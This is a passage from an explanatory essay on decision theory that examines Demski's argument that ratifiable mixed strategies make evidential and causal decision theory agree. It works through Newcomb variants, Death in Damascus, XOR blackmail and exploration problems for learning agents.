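| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shell 2 | Nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | Nothing | $200 | $20 |

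Picking shell 1 for certain is ratifiable, because an agent who does so expects to find 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If the predictor's chance of forecasting each shell equals the agent's probability of picking it, then picking shell 2 two-thirds of the time and shell 3 one-third of the time is also stable, and each of those shells is worth about $73. Harper advises choosing, among the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's present beliefs.

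In this game, the size of epsilon can change which strategies EDT and CDT agree on, although epsilon doesn't create the agreement. If the agent must pick each shell at least 1% of the time, then an agent who picks shell 1 98% of the time values it at 9.8 cents, but values shell 2 at 0.01 × $10 + 0.01 × $200 = $2.10, so favouring shell 1 is no longer stable. With an epsilon of 0.01%, shell 2 is worth only 2.1 cents, and favouring shell 1 is stable again.

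### The tickle defence

Demski describes the proofs as versions of the tickle defence, the philosopher Ellery Eells's argument that EDT already recommends two-boxing. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name by imagining an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she has the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

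Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that works like the tickle, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Her choice and the prediction must have a common cause. If she is rational, this cause can affect her choice only by affecting what she believes and wants. So if she knows what she believes and wants, her choice is no further evidence about the cause. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among the defence's key ideas the strong premise that the agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her rational deliberation, and that she knows this.

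Demski's theorem requires the agent to know only its strategy, not the beliefs and desires that led to it. This avoids the philosopher Paul Horwich's objection that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. The random draw also keeps edt(a) defined for every action. For Eells's agent, it may be undefined for some actions if she knows herself well enough to be certain what she will do.

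The philosopher David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face Newcomb's problem. But he thought a decision theory should also advise agents who cannot tell exactly how strong their desires are, or whose choices also depend on other things. His objection applies to Demski's theorem too, since the agent who didn't know its strategy was in this position and the two theories gave it opposite advice. Huttegger replies that one should compare the best versions of the theories, and that CDT is also demanding, because it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship. This reply is fair if the aim is to compare ideal agents, but making it means conceding that the theories differ for everyone else.

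Even an ideal agent has to acquire the self-knowledge. Skyrms modelled an EDT agent who keeps revising her probability of two-boxing, moving towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential expectation. He assumed that her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million as she becomes surer what she will choose. If she starts undecided, one-boxing has the higher expectation, so she becomes more inclined to one-box. The evidence weakens as she does, until one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only 0.001 compared with two-boxing. The two options then have equal expectations, and she stops, almost sure that she will one-box. Huttegger answers that she has no reason to stop deliberating at a tie while her choice still carries evidence about the million. In his model she keeps learning about her own inclinations, the evidence keeps weakening, and she ends up certain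 that she will two-box. He accepts that this can fail if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by deliberating.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability and its use in causal decision theory

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, anticipated the separate nodes for decision and action by distinguishing between choosing an act and performing it. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that an agent should pick whichever act best suits "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Someone who has decided to take one box is confident that the million is there, so she would now prefer to take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Her decision is therefore not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty and still prefers two-boxing by $1,000, so that decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped to get CDT's answer without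 using causal concepts.

To apply Jeffrey's ratifiability test, an agent considers what would happen if it decided on one act but performed another, so an EDT agent can apply the test only if such a slip has a positive probability. Slips play the same part in Jeffrey's argument as exploration does in Demski's, and in both, a positive probability is not enough to make EDT agree with CDT. Skyrms points out that if the agent remains slightly unsure which act it will perform, a misleading correlation between the act and the prediction can survive to the end of deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not always bring EDT into line with CDT. Joyce argues that even where it does, the reasons for requiring ratifiability are causal, so the resulting theory is no longer purely evidential.

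Skyrms also constructs a case in which EDT and CDT value an act differently however sure the agent becomes of her choice. A nice demon predicts which of two acts she will choose and arranges a reward for that act only, worth 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2. She is certain that the prediction is correct, so edt(Act 1) = 1 and edt(Act 2) = 2 throughout her deliberation. But if she becomes sure that she will choose Act 1, she also becomes sure that only Act 1 will be rewarded, so cdt(Act 2) falls to 0 while edt(Act 2) stays at 2. This does not contradict Demski's theorem, because the demon's prediction matches the act itself, which implementability forbids.

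Supporters of CDT also adopted ratifiability. Schwarz illustrates why with a choice between a white box and a black box. The white box has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars and otherwise contains one dollar, so CDT values opening it at $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But an agent who chooses the white box learns that the predictor has almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box. Schwarz reports that a popular response to such cases in the early 1980s was to require CDT agents to choose ratifiable options. Harper goes further and claims that only ratifiable options can be rational choices.

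Demski infers that defenders of CDT cannot reject the theorem's ratifiability assumption, since they rely on it themselves. This argument is stronger against Harper than against CDT's defenders in general. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) describes Frank Arntzenius's principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. This principle supports ratifiability. Joyce agrees with Arntzenius that deliberation may end in a probability distribution over actions, but he denies that later regret makes the action irrational. Halpern sides with Joyce, saying that the agent should choose whatever CDT recommends, and "if this results in some regret after the fact, then so be it".

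Even Harper could accept ratifiability without accepting Demski's premise. An option passes Harper's test if it would still look best on the hypothesis that the agent chose it, so she can test every option without knowing which one she will choose. Demski's theorem requires the agent to actually know its strategy while evaluating its actions. A defender of CDT can therefore use ratifiability to rule out unstable choices and still maintain that EDT gives bad advice to agents who lack this knowledge.

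Evidential decision theorists who favour one-boxing have more reason to object to the assumption. In the worked example, an agent that knows its strategy can stably follow only one, which yields $990 on average, while the 0.99 strategy yields an average of $1,000,010. Such a theorist can accept every step of the proof and still say that EDT agrees with CDT only because ratifiability removes the evidence EDT relied on.

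## Predictors that foresee the random choice

A supporter of EDT can also resist the theorem by rejecting implementability, the assumption that only the mixed strategy and a random draw determine the action. The theorem holds only if nobody could have known the result of the draw beforehand. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls implementability "the hardest one to swallow" of the theorem's remaining assumptions.

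### What the draw must be independent of

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem carries out its strategy with a stack of 100 numbered tickets. It turns over the top ticket, takes both boxes if the number is 100, and otherwise takes only the opaque box. In a causal diagram, the ticket is an extra variable with an arrow into the action. Implementability allows this if the ticket affects other things only through the action. A witness who sees the agent take both boxes can infer that the ticket was 100. This doesn't affect the theorem, because both theories count whatever the witness does next as an effect of the action.

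Now suppose that someone shuffled the stack yesterday and the predictor looked at the top ticket. Arrows then run from the ticket to the prediction and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. When an agent that already knows its strategy considers taking both boxes, it also learns that the ticket must be number 100, so the predictor must have left the box empty. The proof required P(s | a, d) = P(s | d), which fails if s includes the prediction.

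The theorem would still fail if the agent saw the ticket too. The agent would then know what was in the box, but it would also know which action it would take. The other action would therefore have probability zero, so EDT could not assign it a value.

Schwarz makes a similar distinction about agents who end their deliberation undecided. Some predictors can foresee only that the agent will be undecided, while others can also foresee how the indecision will be resolved. Leslie (1991) describes a predictor of the second kind, called Professor Laplace. The narrator has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and the professor has predicted him correctly every time. Such a predictor is possible if the agent is a computer program whose "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, because anyone who runs the same program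 from the same starting point will get the same numbers.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem treats randomising differently. If the predictor expects the agent to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty, so it doesn't have to foresee how the coin lands. But this rule makes his version a poor test of the two theories under forced exploration. If exploring counts as conscious randomising, the box is empty under every strategy, so both theories recommend two-boxing. With epsilon at 0.01, the agent then collects $990 on average.

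### Newcomb's problem with a foreseen draw

Without Nozick's rule, the two theories disagree when the predictor foresees the draw, even if the agent knows its own strategy. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and the predictor always knows which action the draw will produce. It puts the million in the opaque box exactly when that action is one-boxing.

| What the agent knows about its strategy | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes | CDT: one box | CDT: both boxes |
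|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes one box with probability 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| It takes one box with probability 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential expectations are the same in both rows because the action reveals the contents of the box whatever the strategy was. The causal expectations use the probability of the million given the strategy alone, which is 0.99 in one row and 0.01 in the other. In each row, the causal expectation is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, so CDT recommends taking both.

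The only stable strategy for an EDT agent is therefore to take one box 99% of the time, which yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. The only stable strategy for a CDT agent is to take both boxes 99% of the time, which yields 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Of that $10,990, $10,000 comes from the 1% of cases in which exploration makes the CDT agent take one box.

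EDT and CDT can disagree even if the predictor foresees only some of the draws. Suppose it foresees a fraction q of them and otherwise goes by the agent's strategy, supplying the million if the agent favours one-boxing. An agent that knows it favours one-boxing is sure to find the million if it takes one box. If it takes both, it finds the million only if the predictor failed to foresee the draw, which has probability 1 − q. One-boxing therefore raises the probability of the million by q, and EDT recommends it if q × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. The same condition applies to an agent that favours two-boxing. With stakes this large, the theories disagree if the predictor foresees slightly more than one draw in a thousand, so the draw has to be almost perfectly secure for them to agree.

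### Matching pennies and Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem the predictor rewards one of the actions, but in other problems the predictor is an opponent, and the agent randomises to avoid being predicted. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. If the opponent predicts well but can't foresee a random draw, the agent's stable strategy is to show each side with probability 1/2. Each side then has an expected value of 1/2 under both theories.

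Death in Damascus takes its name from an old tale. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and will go to that city. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 0.1.

Suppose first that Death knows the man's strategy but can't foresee his draw, so Death makes a separate draw with the same probabilities. If the man stays with probability p, both theories value staying at 1 − p and fleeing at p − 0.1. These values are equal when p is 0.55, so each theory permits only one strategy, which is to stay 55% of the time and flee 45%. He then survives 49.5% of the time. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) analyses a similar version, in which the man can toss a fair coin that Death can't predict, and finds that EDT recommends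 tossing it.

If Death can foresee the draw, the man dies whatever he does. EDT values staying at 0 and fleeing at −0.1, so with epsilon at 0.01 an EDT agent stays 99% of the time. CDT's values are the same as before, because a man who knows only his strategy still assigns probability p to Death being in Damascus. The CDT agent therefore stays 55% of the time and expects 0.45 from either city. He actually averages −0.045, because he always dies and loses another 0.1 the 45% of the time he flees. The EDT agent averages −0.001.

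Demski sharpens the contrast with a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before playing and always wins. The agent may also decline to play, which is worth 1/4. An agent that values heads and tails at 1/2 each will keep playing and get nothing each time, while an EDT agent that understands the game will decline. Demski attributes the first agent's losses to its beliefs about what its other move would have earned, rather than to the unfairness of the game.

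In that game, an ordinary causal diagram would already show the opponent's reply as an effect of the agent's move, so a CDT agent that used it would also decline. Death in Damascus is harder for CDT because Death made the prediction before the man chose. The physical diagram therefore puts the prediction upstream of the choice, and the man expects 0.45 because he uses this diagram.

### XOR blackmail

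Both of these cases favour EDT if one judges by average winnings. XOR blackmail favours CDT by the same standard. Soares and Fallenstein described an early version, in which an honest researcher who can predict a stock-trading AI from its source code sends it a demand for money. The researcher sends the demand only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the AI would pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) replaces the scandal with a house that may have termites. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

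Suppose a disaster costing $1,000,000 has a probability of 0.01, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. The blackmailer knows whether the disaster has happened and whether the agent would pay on receiving a letter. It sends a letter explaining all this only if the disaster has happened or the agent would pay, but not both. Paying does nothing to prevent or repair the disaster.

Demski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, at first struggled to draw a causal diagram for this problem because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the action. The solution has five variables. Two of them, the disaster and the agent's disposition (what it would do if it saw the letter), have no parents, and both have arrows into the letter. The action depends on the letter and the disposition. If the letter arrives, the agent does what it is disposed to do, and otherwise it pays nothing. The utility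 depends on the action and the disaster.

Exploration makes the agent's response to the letter random, but the blackmailer foresees how the draw will come out. With epsilon at 0.01, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

| Would the agent pay? | Disaster? | Letter? | Probability if it favours paying | Probability if it favours refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
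| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| No | No | No | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Once the letter has arrived, only the two middle rows remain. In one the agent pays and there is no disaster, and in the other it refuses and there is a disaster. So edt(pay) = −$1,000 and edt(refuse) = −$1,000,000. These values hold for every positive epsilon and for either strategy, so EDT recommends paying. *Functional Decision Theory* emphasises that the tickle defence doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Ratifiability doesn't help either, since the agent still prefers to pay when it knows it will.

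In CDT, the probability of disaster given the letter depends on the agent's strategy. An agent that favours refusing gives disaster a probability of 0.0099 / 0.0198 = 0.5, so cdt(refuse) = −$500,000 and cdt(pay) = −$501,000. An agent that favours paying thinks disaster very unlikely, and expects to lose about $102 by refusing and $1,102 by paying. CDT recommends refusing in both cases, because paying costs $1,000 and changes nothing else.

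Before any letter arrives, what the agent would do is independent of the disaster. The two become correlated only when the agent learns that the letter has come. Similarly, two fair coins are independent, but someone who hears that exactly one landed heads can infer how one landed from seeing the other. The disaster is equally likely for every agent. An agent that always pays receives a letter 99% of the time and loses an extra 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average, while an agent that always refuses never pays. If each must explore 1% of the time, the difference in average losses is about $970.

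Both theories would recommend refusing if the blackmailer knew the agent's strategy but couldn't foresee the random draw. If the agent knew it favoured paying, it could infer from the letter that there was no disaster, so it would lose nothing by refusing. If it knew it favoured refusing, it could infer that the disaster had happened, so paying would only add $1,000 to its losses.

CDT refuses to pay in the original problem, but its reasoning is also odd. Suppose the disaster has happened and the letter has arrived. A CDT agent thinks that if it paid, it would suffer the disaster and lose another $1,000. But then the blackmailer would have mistakenly sent a letter to an agent that paid despite a disaster, and by stipulation the blackmailer never makes mistakes. A functional decision theory agent also refuses, but it considers what would have happened if its procedure for responding to letters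 had produced a different answer. It concludes that if it were disposed to pay, the letter would not have come.

XOR blackmail made Demski much less confident that the agreement theorem showed anything general about CDT and EDT. Demski had expected to dismiss problems that violate implementability as unfair, since they prevent an agent from learning about causes by experiment. But a note added to *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* calls XOR blackmail a "counterexample-in-spirit", because it violates implementability without seeming unfair. In an intuitive sense, paying doesn't prevent the disaster, but an EDT agent could not discover this by exploring.

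By 2018 Demski had come to think that XOR blackmail shouldn't count as a counterexample, because it calls for updateless reasoning. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received any evidence. From that earlier standpoint, EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. Demski contrasts the case with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can run an exact copy of the agent in its actual situation. The blackmailer has to work out how the agent would respond to a letter that may never be sent, which is like running a copy and showing it a fake letter. An agent that sees the letter should therefore either reason updatelessly or doubt that the letter is real.

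This may well be the best way to handle the problem, but it doesn't restore agreement between the theories as the theorem defines them. Both agents in the theorem evaluate their actions using everything they know. When they do this in XOR blackmail, the CDT agent refuses to pay and the EDT agent pays.

### Does implementability assume causation?

Demski also considers the objection that implementability implicitly brings causal reasoning into EDT. EDT ignores the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram, but implementability depends on that direction, since anything correlated with the draw must come after it.

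A variant of Newcomb's problem illustrates the charge. Suppose that, instead of a predictor, a machine fills the opaque box after the agent takes it, but only if the agent left the other box behind. The joint distribution of actions and winnings is the same as with a predictor that foresees every draw, so EDT one-boxes in both problems, while CDT one-boxes only with the machine. Implementability allows the machine problem, where the correlation is causal, but excludes the predictor problem, where the theories disagree. The charge therefore has some force against using the theorem to argue that EDT matches CDT in general, although an EDT agent doesn't have to believe in implementability to make its choices.

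Demski's reply concerns how an agent could acquire a causal diagram. In a medical trial, researchers assign the treatment at random so that it won't be correlated with anything else about the patients. If the healthier patients always drew the treatment, the researchers would credit it with their good health. An agent that explores is running such a trial on its own actions. If a predictor foresees its random choices, the agent will find the million whenever it takes one box and an empty box whenever it takes both. It will probably conclude that taking one box causes the million to be there. A CDT agent with that causal diagram would one-box, as EDT recommends.

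Leslie's narrator has run this trial twenty thousand times. To him, the professor's record seems a strong reason to take only the opaque box, but the reasons for taking both seem as strong as ever. He knows that the professor acted first, so he does not need to infer the causal diagram from his own trials. Demski's reply works best for an agent that has no other source of causal knowledge.

Demski went further and proposed a "law of logical causality". Under this law, an agent that already knows its strategy must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to that action. Death's destination is then an effect of the man's choice, and the foreseeing predictor's forecast is an effect of the agent's. CDT would therefore agree with EDT in both problems. Most philosophers who defend CDT would reject the rule, because they take causes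 to be physical influences, and on that view nothing the agent does today can affect what a predictor did yesterday.

Demski conceded that the argument from experiments was not very strong, and that implementability requires an agent to place enormous trust in its source of randomness. The version of the theorem that replaces the random draw with the agent's own uncertainty doesn't require this trust, but the agent's beliefs about what it will do must still screen off its action from everything earlier. The two theories would still give different recommendations if an opponent could predict the action better than the agent can.

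### Copies of an agent and correlated slips

Jessica Taylor raised an objection that involves no predictor. Suppose someone makes two copies of a deterministic agent, moves them far apart, gives them the same information and asks each to choose an action. A rational agent that is unsure what either copy will do should regard their actions as perfectly correlated. Demski had suggested that whatever is correlated with an action in this way is one of its effects. But the two actions can't each be an effect of the other, because causal diagrams don't allow loops.

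Demski answered that "CDT" here means a version that uses logical instead of physical causation. Both copies run the same computation, so an agent that determines the computation's output also determines what its copy does. Taylor replied that if each decision controls the other, the model still seems to contain a loop. She granted that this matters less for exact copies, because there is only one logical fact about what the computation outputs. But two agents that aren't identical may still make correlated decisions, and then no single output determines both. Adding an earlier fact on which both decisions depend would give the action another parent, which implementability forbids.

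Even for exact copies, Demski's answer makes the theories agree by changing CDT. The change reverses CDT's recommendation in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Two prisoners must each stay silent or confess. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 4 and the other gets 0. Confessing is better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does, so ordinary CDT recommends it even against a copy. With logical causation, a CDT agent can ensure that both copies stay silent, and it does so because 3 is more than 1.

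Exploration makes two copies' actions independent only if their random draws are independent. Suppose the copies know their shared strategy, and each explores using its own random numbers. Neither copy's action then gives any evidence about the other's, so EDT recommends confessing. If they use the same random numbers, they always act alike, and EDT recommends staying silent.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already raised essentially this difficulty for Jeffrey's ratifiability test, which relies on slips between choosing an act and performing it. He imagined two prisoners who are psychological twins and whose slips are correlated, although neither slip causes the other. A prisoner who knows her own choice can infer what her twin has probably chosen, but not whether either of them will slip. Brad Armendt discusses the case in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*.

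For example, suppose that both have chosen to confess, that each has a 1% chance of slipping and staying silent, and that they always slip together. Her twin then always does what she does, so edt(silent) = 3 and edt(confess) = 1. EDT therefore recommends silence, even though she knows she has chosen to confess. The causal expectations are 0.03 for silence and 1.03 for confessing, so CDT recommends confessing. EDT still recommends silence if the correlation is imperfect, as long as her twin slips on more than 34% of the occasions when she does.

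Ellery Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended EDT by arguing that a rational agent should regard the direction of any slip as random. They reasoned that if she believed her act would match her twin's however she deliberated, she would have no real decision to make, and decision theory could not help her. Armendt calls the condition they need symmetric fallibility. In his version, given that her twin confesses, she must be as likely to choose silence and confess by mistake as to choose confession and stay silent by mistake. Correlated slips break this symmetry, because her twin's confession makes a slip towards confessing more likely than a slip towards silence.

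Armendt accepts that an agent with no control over her act has no decision to make, but points out that an agent whose slips are correlated can still have most of her control. In the example, each prisoner carries out her choice 99% of the time. Eells and Sober had suggested that decision theory applies to a lesser degree as the asymmetry grows, so that EDT fails only to the extent that decision theory doesn't apply. Armendt doubts that there are such degrees, and adds that EDT would still give bad advice in problems to which it partly applied. He also imagines an agent who believes that space aliens influence her choice in a random 1% of the problems she faces. Nobody would say that decision theory can't guide her in the other 99%, and she can't tell in advance which problems those are.

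Jeffrey later questioned, in his chapter *Decision*, whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. He models the agent and the predictor as drawing separately from one urn, which contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. At first, the agent's ticket is evidence about the proportion and so about the predictor's ticket. If every proportion is equally likely, the probability that the predictor draws a "2" is two-thirds if the agent draws a "2" and one-third if the agent draws a "1". As the agent becomes surer of the proportion, its own ticket becomes weaker evidence about the predictor's. EDT recommends two-boxing once the difference between those two probabilities falls below 0.001.

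The proportion in the urn corresponds to the mixed strategy in Demski's theorem, and the separate draws correspond to implementability. Jeffrey has to suppose that all the tickets are the same to get perfect prediction. EDT then recommends one-boxing up to the moment of decision, but Jeffrey finds the premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". His doubt doesn't apply to a predictor that looks at the agent's ticket, because the urn could then contain any mixture.

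## What an agent learns from actions it takes only by chance

The agents discussed so far have mostly known how their problems work, and exploration has kept EDT's expectations defined. An agent that must learn what its actions do has another reason to explore, because it gets no data about an action it never takes. This reason also applies to CDT, because a CDT agent that isn't given its payoffs has to learn them by experiment.

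The argument is strongest for decisions that recur. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should sometimes try one that looks poor, since a good result will guide later plays. In a one-off decision, whatever the agent learns by exploring comes too late to use.

### How an untried action stays misjudged

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists "untaken actions are not observable" as one of the obstacles. Its example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10 using expectations from a logical inductor. A logical inductor works like a market in which traders bet on statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet badly lose their money. The agent is not guaranteed to learn to take the $10.

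*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how a rich trader can stop such an agent from ever trying an option. In the five-and-ten problem, the trader would sell contracts for $1 that pay whatever the agent gets from taking the $10 bill, with a refund if the agent takes the $5 bill instead. The low price leads the agent to value the $10 bill at $1, so it takes the $5 bill. The trader refunds the contracts, loses nothing, and can do the same in the next round. But if the agent takes the $10 bill one time in a hundred whatever the price, the trader loses $9 on each contract in those rounds and eventually runs out of money.

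### Forecasts that experience keeps contradicting

An agent can take an action many times and still misjudge its value. Demski therefore proposes that nobody should be able to correct a learning agent's expectations systematically. The proposal builds on the simpler idea that supposing something that is true should lead to true conclusions. Someone who asks what follows if 2 + 2 = 4 should get ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, an agent that asks what would happen if it took the action it is about to take should get the right answer. Over many similar decisions, its forecasts for the actions it takes should not be consistently too high or too low.

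The earlier game of matching pennies, in which the opponent sees the agent's move, shows how a CDT agent can fail this test. Suppose the agent assumes that the opponent's coin would have stayed the same if its own had been different. Whenever it shows heads and loses, it then believes that tails would have won. If h is its probability of showing heads, its causal expectations are:

cdt(heads) = h × 0 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h

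cdt(tails) = h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0 = h

The agent prefers whichever side it thinks is less likely to show, so h and both expectations settle near 1/2. It gets 0 in every round, as an EDT agent would expect.

The CDT agent therefore turns down the option of not playing, which is worth 1/4, and so gives up 250 over a thousand rounds. (Demski's post names the EDT agent as the one that keeps chasing the 1/2, but the set-up implies that it is the CDT agent.)

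More exploration would not help. The agent has already shown each side of its coin hundreds of times and lost every time. It is wrong about what it would have won by showing the other side in the same round, which it cannot observe in any trial. It needs a causal diagram in which its coin affects the opponent's, and under Demski's principle it should adopt one.

The principle does not cover actions the agent never takes, which Demski calls a major caveat. In XOR blackmail without exploration, for example, a CDT agent that gets the letter always refuses to pay and correctly expects to find that the disaster has happened. An EDT agent that gets the letter always pays and correctly expects that the disaster has not happened. Neither agent's experience ever contradicts its forecasts, so they can go on acting differently forever.

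Forced exploration closes this gap, but the result is awkward for the principle. With epsilon at 0.01, the CDT agent that favours refusing expects to lose about $500,000 whether it refuses or pays, but it actually loses $1,000,000 whenever it refuses a letter and $1,000 whenever it pays. Anyone could correct those forecasts, but an agent that acted on the corrected figures would pay, and agents that pay do worse on average. Accurate forecasts for each action therefore do not ensure a good policy.

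### Accidental and deliberate actions

In a comment on *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the consequences of an action often depend on why the agent took it. If an agent defects against someone because of an exploration step, the other person may forgive the defection and keep cooperating. Exploration then gives the agent a well-defined expectation of what happens when it defects, but that expectation is the wrong one to use when deciding whether to defect on purpose.

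Suppose an agent with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier meets each partner twice and always stays silent at the second meeting. The partner stays silent at the first meeting, and confesses at the second only if the agent deliberately confessed at the first. The agent gets 3 + 3 = 6 if it stays silent both times, 4 + 3 = 7 if it confesses by accident at the first meeting, and 4 + 0 = 4 if it confesses deliberately. An agent that confesses only when it explores gets 7 each time it confesses, so it concludes that confessing is better. Once it starts confessing on purpose, it gets 4 each time. Its occasional accidental silences still earn 6, so it switches back, and the cycle can start again.

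This objection doesn't favour either theory. The agent's random draw determines its action independently of everything earlier, so a causal estimate based on these trials would also be 7. EDT and CDT agree here, as Demski's theorem implies, but both are wrong about what would happen if the agent changed its strategy.

Kokotajlo suggests treating conditional probability as basic, so that the agent could assign a value to an action without ever taking it. Demski largely accepts the objection but replies that this remedy helps only somewhat, because it gives good answers only if the agent already knows enough about the structure of its situation. An agent that already knows its partners forgive accidents can work out the 4 by reasoning, but otherwise it must sometimes explore to learn this.

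### When the size of epsilon decides the verdict

Exploration can also mislead an agent if something else makes it take the same action. The cosmic-ray problem described earlier shows how, once epsilon enters the calculation. An agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray will hit it, force it to go right and cost it another 1,000. Suppose the agent favours going left, and otherwise goes right only when it explores. If r is the probability of a ray, then

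P(ray | right) = r / (r + (1 − r) × epsilon)

A ray causes about 999 of every 1,000 right turns when epsilon is one in a billion, but only about one in 1,000 when epsilon is one in a thousand. The table also shows what happens if the right path is itself worth +10.

| Epsilon | Chance of a ray, given a right turn | EDT's value if the right path is worth −10 | EDT's value if the right path is worth +10 |
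|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | −1,009 | −989 |
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | −11 | 9 |

A CDT agent values going right at almost exactly −10 or +10, whatever epsilon is. When the right path is worth −10, EDT's error is harmless because both theories recommend going left. When it is worth +10, an EDT agent with the smaller epsilon goes left and misses the better path, while one with the larger epsilon goes right.

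The conclusion about whether EDT finds the better path changes when epsilon is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the probability of a ray. If a ray caused a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the change would come at an epsilon of about 10%. The exploration constraint requires only that epsilon be positive, so two people who both apply it could reach opposite conclusions.

What the agent learns also depends on which path it favours at the start. If it favours the right path, nearly all its right turns are deliberate, and it values that path at almost 10 however small epsilon is. With a small epsilon, favouring left and favouring right are both stable. An agent that starts by favouring left is stuck in much the same way as the agent that always takes the $5, except that it has misleading data instead of no data.

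Implementability excludes this problem because the ray is a cause of the action other than the agent's strategy. But a real agent can malfunction, and its designers may not know how often. The agent could protect itself by recording which right turns came from its own random draws and using only those to estimate the path's value. With epsilon at one in a billion, though, it would get an average of one usable trial per billion decisions.

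### When one trial may be fatal

A large epsilon gives the agent better data, but some experiments are too dangerous to try. Demski illustrates this with the scary door problem. An agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a certain shade of red hide monsters that would destroy the universe if disturbed. It can't find out without opening one, and if the doors are safe, it will sometimes have good reasons to open them.

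Suppose the agent gives the monsters a probability of one in a thousand and values the universe at 10,000,000. It expects to come across a thousand such doors, each worth 1 to open if they are safe. Opening the first door risks an expected loss of 10,000 for an expected gain of about 1,000, so given its beliefs and values, it should leave the doors shut. If the doors are safe, it will never find out and will miss a gain of 1,000.

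An agent that must open each door with a probability of at least 1% has at least a 63% chance of opening one or more of the first hundred. A smaller epsilon only delays this, so with an epsilon of one in a million, the chance reaches 63% after a million doors. An agent therefore can't be both guaranteed to eventually learn the truth and free to avoid any experiment it considers too risky. Demski's principle about correctable forecasts applies only to actions the agent keeps taking, so it doesn't require the agent to open the door.

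Learning theorists call such dangers traps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies them as the main difficulty for agents that learn by acting. It proves that a single policy can achieve the best possible long-run value in every environment of a limited class, roughly those in which the agent can recover from its early mistakes.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested several learners on a milder trap. Each learner repeatedly chose between two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, pulling the better arm could also bring a penalty of 1,000. Some learners were Bayesian and started with a definite probability that the world was risky. Others were infra-Bayesian, meaning they can consider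 a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case.

The Bayesian learners either chose greedily, always pulling the arm with the higher expected reward, or used Thompson sampling, a form of exploration in which the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The infra-Bayesian learner chose greedily by worst-case value and used randomness only to break ties. These were the results when 99% of the worlds were risky:

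| Learner | Initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| Infra-Bayesian, greedy | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |

The learner's initial estimate of the risk mattered far more than its method of exploration. Exploration almost doubled the catastrophe rate when that estimate was accurate, and made little difference when it was badly wrong. Caution can also increase regret, which is the reward a learner misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian whose estimate was accurate.

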